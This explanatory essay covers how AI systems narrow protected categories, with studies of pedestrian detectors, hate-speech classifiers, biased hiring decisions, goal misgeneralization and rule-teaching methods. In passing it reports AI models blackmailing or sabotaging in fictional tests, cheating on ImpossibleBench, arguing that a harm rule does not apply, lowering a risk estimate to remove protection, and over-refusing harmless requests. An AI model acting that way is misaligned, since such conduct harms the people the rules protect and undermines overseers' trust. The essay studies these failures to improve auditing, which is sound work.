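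The correction can change a study's conclusion. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested whether software that identifies human actions changed its predictions when only a person's skin tone changed. Some pairs of skin tones appeared to cause significantly more changes than others, but nearly all of these results disappeared after the correction. According to the paper, the data may have been too unrealistic to expose a bias.

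If a system misses none of 300 independent cases, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of cases.

The cases must be independent. Ten video frames of the same person are nearly the same case, so 300 frames of 30 people may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases. That would put the limit at about 10%.

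### Kinds of case that nobody listed

Both calculations apply only to the population from which the auditor drew the cases. Suppose 2% of the people a robot meets wear reflective work clothes, and the robot misses all of them. If the list includes no such people, the robot could pass all 300 cases even though it misses at least 2% of the people it meets, twice the apparent limit. Adding more cases of the kinds already listed would not reveal the problem.

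Automatic emergency brakes have shown a similar problem. ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (October 2026) reported on night tests of six cars by ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club. ADAC found the highest speed at which each car could still avoid a dummy without high-visibility clothing, then changed the dummy's clothing. Every car stopped for an adult dummy in an ordinary safety vest, but nearly all failed to recognise a dummy in the standard reflective clothing of road workers and rescue crews, or recognised it too late. All six recognised a child dummy in dark clothes, but almost all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag.

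Neither the law nor standard test protocols, such as those of the European safety-rating body Euro NCAP, required cars to pass this test. According to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, all cars newly registered in Germany since July 2026 must have emergency brakes that detect pedestrians. A car could meet this requirement and still miss these people. ADAC suspects the fault is more likely to be in the software that classifies road users than in the sensors, and its experts think reflective strips near the ground may confuse the software.

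The test has limits. ADAC ran each car at the highest speed it could handle, so even a slight delay in braking could cause a collision. It also changed the child's clothing and added the bag at the same time, so their separate effects are unclear. But an earlier American test found a similar problem. *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (Smith, 2025) reports that two of three cars hit dummies with reflective strips but at least slowed down for dummies in black. The third car hit only one dummy, which was wearing reflective clothing. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing because it helps human drivers see them.

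An auditor can roughly estimate how much a list leaves out by asking two groups to write lists separately. Suppose each group names 20 kinds of pedestrian, and 10 kinds appear on both lists. Each group named half of the kinds the other found, so each list probably covers about half of all kinds, which suggests a total of about 40. The two lists together contain 30 kinds, so about 10 are missing. This estimate is too low if both groups tend to overlook the same kinds.

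### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Evidence that pedestrian detectors miss children has held up better than evidence that they miss people with darker skin. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on street images and first reported that they missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. In a revised version, the difference almost vanished.

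| Group | Average share missed by the eight detectors |
|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% |
| Children | 43.89% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.15% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.71% |
| Men | 20.32% |
| Women | 21.52% |

The skin-tone data came from only one of the study's four image sets. In that set, three of the detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. The gap between men and women was small overall but grew at night, when the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

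The gap for children was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set, although the images contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. The researchers suggest that the detectors miss children because they look smaller. Comparing children with adults who are far enough away to look the same size would test this explanation. Children whom a car misses are in the same danger whatever the cause, but knowing the cause would help engineers choose a remedy.

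*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a newer detector, YOLO11, and also found no consistent disadvantage for people with darker skin. The detector's recall barely differed by perceived gender and ethnicity in one set of images, and it was higher for people with darker skin in another.

A system can recognise a pedestrian and still not stop for her. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the recognition step by describing each scene to a language model in words. They wrote 3,157 scenarios in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added different descriptions of that person, and asked whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, had a median stopping rate of about 70% across all the descriptions but stopped for "paralysed" pedestrians only 10% of the time. It stopped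 61% of the time for women and 92% when the scenario did not mention gender.

The other three models, Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o, typically stopped almost every time, but all three stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians. That result is ambiguous because "paralysed" may suggest that the person cannot step into the road. Changing one word can change more than one fact, so an auditor should check what else the new word implies. The difference between women and pedestrians of unstated gender is harder to explain this way.

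### Changing only the group

Moderation systems determine which attacks count as hate speech, and their recall varies by the group attacked. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 80.6% of hateful statements overall, but its recall ranged from 85.1% for attacks on religion to 73.0% for attacks on sexuality. But the statements differed between groups, so the ones about sexuality may have been harder to classify.

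Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by inserting the names of seven groups into the same 421 sentence patterns. The patterns came from HateCheck, a published set of tests for hate-speech detectors. For the 325 hateful patterns, the researchers calculated

excess miss rate = the group's miss rate − the average miss rate of the other six groups

All four language models in the study had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview's miss rate for attacks on women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points above. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the same sentence about women as "personal dislike toward a specific individual".

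Some of this difference may be defensible. A model might reasonably treat a threat against "that woman" as personal, because the phrase is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But this cannot explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women as a group.

Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess miss rates for women were still 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list.

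### Making the test realistic

A system can pass a simple test but still treat groups differently in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide whom to interview for a job. The résumés differed only in details, such as names, that suggested the candidate's race or gender. With simple prompts that included an instruction against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally.

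The researchers kept those instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name and culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A rule against racial and sex discrimination also protects white and male applicants, but the simple test had given no sign that the models would disadvantage them.

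Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Adding details about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning first. They returned when the researchers added the top-10% requirement, this time in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

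Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. This is a reason to compare decisions across matched cases even when a model explains its decisions. The tests usually lacked a detailed job description, so they were still simpler than real hiring, and the models tested are now old. An auditor testing the route-planning model should include the deadlines and delivery targets the model would be given in real use.

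### Finding a concept and showing that it matters

Researchers can also look for the category inside a system by training a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). If the probe can detect from the activations whether a route passes children, the model has information about children, but it may not use that information when it plans the route. Training can also change the representations a probe relies on.

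To find out whether a concept affects decisions, researchers can change it and observe what happens. Karvonen and Marks did this with race and gender in four open models. At each layer of a model, they averaged the activations for two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and used the difference between the averages, after rescaling, to define a direction u of length 1. They then edited every activation v as follows:

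v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 3 and 1, b is 2, and the edit sets every candidate's value along the direction to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when a résumé suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using unrelated examples. This is good evidence that the directions influenced the decisions. An edit can also change behaviour by damaging the model, so the researchers gave the edited models a general knowledge test. Scores fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others.

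Each direction may also carry information that tends to accompany race or gender, so the result does not prove that it represents race or gender alone. A failed edit would also be hard to interpret, since a model might store the same information elsewhere. Results may not transfer between prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite a study by Nguyen and Tan in which a similar method roughly halved racial bias but generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

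For the route planner, researchers could try the reverse edit by strengthening the internal signal for "child" on a route that passes teenagers. If the planner then slowed the robot, it had probably failed before because it didn't treat the teenagers as children. If it still sent the robot past at full speed, even though the same edit worked on other routes, the cause would more likely be how it weighs the rule against its deliveries. Repeating the test with an equally large edit in a random direction would help rule out the possibility that any edit of that size slows the robot.

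### Measuring the opposite error

A system could achieve perfect recall by treating everything as protected, so a test also has to measure false inclusions. Language models can make a related error called over-refusal, in which they apply a prohibition to harmless requests. For example, a model with a rule against helping anyone harm children might refuse to tell a teacher the warning signs of child abuse, withholding information that could help protect children.

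An auditor can measure over-refusal by pairing each forbidden request with a harmless one that uses similar words. Suppose further training raises a model's refusal rate from 95% to 99% on forbidden requests and from 5% to 40% on harmless ones. Reporting only the rate on forbidden requests would make the new version look better.

Moderation systems make a similar mistake when they flag harmless text because it names a group. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's Perspective service correctly flagged 87 hateful samples in the category for gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. Detectors flagged one harmless sample that included the words "I'm glad I'm gay". *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial services flagged too much harmless text about gay, Muslim and Jewish people and missed too much hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

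Matched sentences also help separate a system's treatment of a group from differences in the test set. In Wang and Song's full set of tests, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only identical sentences, the error rate was 3.6 points higher for Black people. Eight of the model's 13 errors involved slurs that members of a group use about themselves, which the test set included for only some groups.

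A refusal can also prevent a fairness test. When Yoldas and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate the gender, ethnicity and other characteristics of pedestrians in images, it refused. Refusing to guess a stranger's ethnicity is often sensible, but here it meant the researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of that part of the study and couldn't check there whether it treated people equally.

### When people disagree about who is protected

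Measuring recall requires knowing who belongs to the protected category, and people may disagree about that. Researchers often settle these disagreements before they calculate recall. Li, Chen and colleagues had two people label each pedestrian as a child or an adult and brought in an arbitrator when they differed. The two labelers agreed closely, and the images included only pedestrians who were reasonably large and easy to see. In more doubtful cases, a single final label can hide a disagreement about what the rule means.

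Suppose ten judges decide whether a rule to slow down near children covers three groups, and an auditor then tests the robot.

| Group | Judges who say the rule applies | Cases | Cases in which the robot slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-olds | 10 of 10 | 100 | 98 |
| Fifteen-year-olds | 6 of 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Eighteen-year-olds still at school | 3 of 10 | 40 | 4 |

A majority vote includes the first two groups and gives a recall of 128 ÷ 160, or 80%. Recall is 98% for the cases that every judge includes and 66% for those that at least one judge includes. An auditor should report all three figures along with the votes. The robot protects nearly everyone whom all the judges include, and most of its apparent failures are failures only if the rule covers teenagers. Whoever wrote the rule needs to decide whether it does, because more training cannot settle that.

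Disagreement about what counts as hate speech can also explain errors that several systems share. All four of Wang and Song's models gave the wrong answer, by HateCheck's standard, on 26 test cases, when about three would be expected by chance. In 24 of them, the models labeled text as hate speech when it abused an individual or a group that HateCheck does not protect, as in "You are human garbage." Many people might also call such abuse hate speech, so an auditor should report these cases separately from attacks on women that a model misses but would catch if they named another group.

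The auditor should also record who the judges are. If the four who exclude fifteen-year-olds are all delivery drivers and the six who include them are all parents, the majority depends on how many of each the auditor recruited. Reporting the drivers' and parents' votes separately would make this clear.

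## How to keep a learned category from narrowing

When a test shows that the delivery robot does not slow down for teenagers, the remedy depends on the cause. If the robot learned too narrow a category, it needs different training cases. If a limit on logged injuries rewarded it for overlooking people, more training cases will not remove that incentive. If a language model can state the rule but its reasoning excludes teenagers, the developer has to change that reasoning or let something else make the decision.

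### Training on cases that separate the categories

The most direct way to correct a mislearned category is to train the system on cases where that category gives the wrong answer. In CoinRun, placing 2% of the coins at random was enough to make the failure much rarer. But developers often do not know which proxy a system has learned, so they cannot pick these cases by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search for them automatically. They also proved that ordinary training can leave a wrong goal uncorrected when such cases are rare.

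The search uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level. In the notation used earlier,

regret of π in θ = (highest V(π′, θ, R) of any policy π′) − V(π, θ, R)

The robot's regret is high on a street where it hits a toddler, because another policy would have gone around her, and low on a street with only upright adults, whichever category it has learned. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training adds a second program, the adversary, which keeps selecting levels where the robot's regret is high. As long as the robot ignores toddlers, the adversary keeps selecting streets with toddlers.

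Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the training is good enough. A policy that can see which level it is in could do the best thing in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets in deployment. In the earlier example, with ε at 0.02, ordinary training could leave the robot with an average loss of more than 0.15. Minimax-regret training would limit that loss to 0.02, provided that the adversary could select every kind of street the robot will meet.

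The researchers then trained agents in three maze games. The share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
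| Keys and chests | Open chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the first game, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal when 1% of the levels separated the goals, and some needed fewer. The most advanced method used an adversary that could edit levels and had access to the best possible score in each. It worked in all three games at every share of goal-separating levels above zero.

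Developers rarely know the best possible score, so the more realistic methods replaced it with the highest score the agent had achieved in the level. This was misleading in the game with keys and chests, because the agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests and the adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret there. In that game, ordinary training did better than the level-editing adversary when the adversary lacked the true best scores. The same problem would arise with a robot that had never found a way around a kneeling road worker, since its records would contain no better result for comparison.

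To correct a mislearned category, minimax-regret training also needs a correct reward, because it cannot fix a reward that favours a narrow category. If the reward deducts points only for hitting people the robot recognises, hitting an unrecognised toddler adds no regret, so it does not lead the adversary to select her street.

A language model can also suggest cases that separate the intended goal from a feature that accompanies it in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained an agent in mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. Two-thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 records of 300 runs and asked how the training might mislead the agent. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that nothing distinguished the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in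 mazes with the cheese anywhere and had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs. They turned its preferences into a reward for the rest of the training, which continued in the original mazes.

With the new reward, the agent found misplaced cheese more often for seven sizes of the region around the corner and about as often for three others. The reward did not help when the region was so small that the cheese was always in the same place. GPT-4 could not do the task itself, so a supervisor may be able to spot a misleading pattern without being able to do the system's job.

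### Keeping several categories open

Another remedy for a mislearned category is to keep more than one category that fits the training data and choose between them later. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tries this in the game of the same name. The wider aim is concept extrapolation, which means safely extending concepts learned in training to new situations.

Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and saved images of what it saw. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between the candidates by looking at one high-scoring image for each. The agent then trained in the new levels using the chosen reward.

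| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

A single human choice helped, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper tests it in only one game. Armstrong and colleagues say ACE uses diversification, a family of methods that train several models, or one model with several outputs, to rely on different features. DivDis, a published method of this kind, trains the outputs to make different predictions about unlabelled examples.

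A cautious system would protect anyone who fits any candidate interpretation of a protected category until a person chooses between them. A robot that kept both "human being" and "upright adult" as candidates would then slow down for a toddler while it waited for an answer. The robot would still fail to slow down for her if all its candidates excluded children.

The robot also cannot keep every candidate. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no features, 2^924 categories fit the labels, and half of them include any given undecided kind of case. Protecting every case that at least one category includes would mean protecting everything the labels had not ruled out. Developers therefore need a short list, which can leave out the right category. The person's choice is also only as informative as the images, so a picture of a toddler cannot settle whether the category should include wheelchair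 users.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

Even if no training case separates the right category from the wrong one, a system could ask for help when it meets such a case in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this as a possible fallback. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* by letting a CoinRun agent ask a second agent which move to make next. The second agent had trained with the coin in random places, so it could supply the right move.

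The researchers tried five measures of how unsure the first agent was about its move, and made it ask for help whenever the measure crossed a threshold. All five worked better than no help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked better than any of the five measures, and about as well as a program that looked for scenes unlike those in training.

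To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). The researchers suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. That may not be true of every CoinRun agent, since Langosco and colleagues found that theirs still responded to the coin a little.

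A robot that mistakes a kneeling road worker for a bollard could be just as unaware of its error. It would be confident, so it would not ask. Random checks avoid this problem because they do not depend on the robot's doubts. Suppose that reviewers look at a random 5% of all encounters, and the robot mistakes 40 kneeling workers for objects. The probability that at least one of them appears in the review is

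1 − 0.95^40 = 0.87

The review would probably reveal the gap, but it would come too late for anyone the robot had already hit.

Help also takes a supervisor's time. Trinh and colleagues left this time out of the agent's reward and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help. If developers penalised the robot for each request, training could teach it to ask less often, including in the cases that matter.

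Giving a language model a way to ask a human can weaken its motive to make a convenient argument when it is under pressure to finish a task. In the ImpossibleBench tests, for example, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could stop and call a human. The timing may matter, though, because Anthropic's internal research model used a similar option less often once it had started reasoning about whether the internet was real.

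### Explaining the reasons for a rule

Developers also try to prevent such arguments by teaching models why a rule exists. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude consisted of short, precise rules, while the current one gives an argument for every value and rule. Researchers disagree about how much these explanations help.

Two studies from 2026 support explaining the reasons for rules. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues, compared a document that only listed rules with one that also explained the values behind the same rules. "Midtraining" means training a model on such documents after its general training on text but before it learns to act as an assistant. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules to justify breaking them.

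*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasons an assistant gives for its own behaviour. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

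Another data set, in which the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. It also measured misconduct, not whether the model had narrowed a rule.

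Khursheed and colleagues, whose models learned to argue that a shiv was too small to matter, had first taught each model one of three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons for the rules. Another said that the model must follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from the rule to favour America. After the researchers rewarded harmful answers, the models were about equally harmful whichever constitution they had learned. They also argued about equally often, and in the same way, that the harm rule did not apply.

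| Study | Where the reasons appeared | Later training that rewarded breaking the rules | Effect of giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | In documents about the rules | Not part of the comparison | Less reinterpretation of rules |
| Kutasov and colleagues | In the assistant's answers | None | Less misconduct in new situations |
| Khursheed and colleagues | In the constitution | Yes | Little difference |

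The difference in later training explains part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it. However, Khursheed and colleagues' three constitutions produced similar results on most tests even before the harmful training began, so the difference in later training may not be the whole explanation.

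The kind of reason given for a rule could also matter. In the third constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason does little to clarify whom the rule protects or how serious an injury must be. A reason based on what happens to victims might leave less room to argue about a shiv, but the experiment did not include one.

The reason given for a rule can even become an excuse for narrowing the category it protects. If the delivery company tells its route planner to slow the robots near children "because they may run into the road", the planner could use that reason to exclude 15-year-olds who are standing still. The company would do better to state the boundary as well as the reason, for example by saying that a child is anyone under 18.

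An independent test suggests that a little contrary training can undo what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional charter for choosing which ship to send on a trade route. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured price over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

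In conversation, the two versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking about the rule would not have revealed the change. The result also bears on Howe and Carroll's question of whether 5% bad responses in a data set would be enough to cause motivated reasoning. Baines and colleagues used supervised examples instead of rewards, but they show that an even smaller share can reverse a model's conduct.

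Documents were also a weak substitute for fine-tuning examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. A document that says "children" includes teenagers may therefore need to give examples involving teenagers. The researchers caution that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies.

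Results from OpenAI are also mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason, though those stories did not teach a constitution. By contrast, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

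### A default for doubtful cases

However well a system learns its category, it will meet cases it cannot classify with confidence. A rule for these cases can take into account that a miss usually does more harm than a false inclusion. Let p be the probability that a case belongs to the protected category, f the cost of a false inclusion and m the cost of a miss. Protecting the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × f, and not protecting it has an expected cost of p × m. Protecting it is cheaper when

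(1 − p) × f < p × m

which rearranges to

p > f ÷ (f + m)

If failing to stop for a person is 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. The robot should stop for anything that has more than a 1% chance of being a person.

Stopping for every doubtful object takes a lot of time when such objects are common. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots meets 10,000 doubtful objects a day, such as bags, shadows and covered bicycles, and each has a 2% chance of being a person. If the robots stop for all of them, they protect 200 people and make 9,800 unnecessary stops. If failing to protect a person counts as much as 99 unnecessary stops, ignoring the objects would be as bad as 19,800 unnecessary stops, so the robots should stop. But if each stop takes 30 seconds, each robot loses an average of 49 minutes a day to unnecessary stops. The company will want to raise the threshold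 for stopping, much as Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

The formula also assumes that every stop does the same amount of harm. If frequent stops block pavements or lead operators to switch the system off, later stops do more harm than the first, and the threshold should be higher. Improving the classifier is a safer way to reduce this harm than raising the threshold, because a better classifier can score most bags well below 1% without scoring people that low too.

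A 1% threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate near 1%. If the classifier gives children in costumes a probability of 0.5% when the true figure is 20%, the robot will drive past them while following the rule exactly. To be confident that fewer than 1% of the objects scored below the threshold are people, an auditor would need to check about 300 independent examples and find no people among them, by the same calculation used earlier for miss rates.

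The default fails completely if the system can argue itself into a lower probability estimate. Claude Mythos 5 did this when it lowered its estimate that a target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%. With a threshold of 1%, it should have stopped at either estimate. If a miss were 49 times as bad as a false inclusion, the threshold would be 2%, and lowering the estimate would have been enough to remove the target's protection.

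A model's reasoning can also make the harm from a miss seem smaller, as the argument about the shiv did. If such an argument reduces m from 99 to 9, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and a case with a 5% probability loses protection even though its probability has not changed.

Developers can make narrowing harder by deciding in advance how serious each kind of error is and having a separate model estimate the probability that a case belongs to the category, without seeing the task's deadline or reward. They can also require the system to cite new evidence before the estimate can fall. In Anthropic's tests, separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised far more signs of a real system than the model did during the attack. This gives some support for separate estimates, though the prompt explains part of the difference. If training rewards the estimating model for faster deliveries, the same pressure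 will affect its estimates.

### Giving the definition, labels and test to other people

A developer who benefits from a narrow category can undermine any of these remedies by changing the definition, the labels or the test. Giving control of all three to people who do not share that benefit addresses the incentive. For the delivery robot, a road-safety authority could define "person", annotators outside the company could label the images, and hospitals could count the injuries. If the company kept control of the test, it could still try several versions and release one that passed by luck.

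Some experiments show that outside judgement helps. The human choice in CoinRun raised the agent's success rate from 65.4% to 71.7%, and GPT-4's comparisons corrected the maze agent in most settings. But nobody in those experiments gained from the wrong category, so they are stronger evidence for the value of extra information than for the value of independence. New York's hiring law provides evidence from a case where real interests were at stake. The State Comptroller's team found many more potential violations than the city department had, though the department's methods may explain the difference just as well as any reluctance to find violations.

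A judge's mistakes also need to differ from those of the system being judged. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing training examples with their preference model, which scores answers during training. This worked even worse than using a language model told to screen out the specific misconduct. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in those situations. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the result could still repeat the developer's errors by using a similar model to label cases.

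The case for public control of definitions rests more on argument. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on legal theory to propose that the public reason directly about cases, with their decisions and reasons then guiding the system as fixed points. If a panel decided that a 15-year-old at a bus stop is a child, every later version of the robot would have to treat that case as covered. This could limit drift, because retraining could not change the answer unnoticed. The paper also proposes ranking principles so that higher ones guide how a system applies lower ones in ambiguous cases.

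Developers could still train a system to pass the decided cases without learning the category behind them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their test reduced misconduct on that test but not on separate measures of misalignment. A panel could avoid this by publishing some of its decisions for training and keeping others secret for testing.

Outsiders have interests too. A pedestrians' association that set the robot's threshold would not have to deal with the 9,800 unnecessary stops, so it might set the threshold too low. The association could instead define who counts as a person and check the labels, while a public authority responsible for both injuries and blocked pavements sets the threshold.
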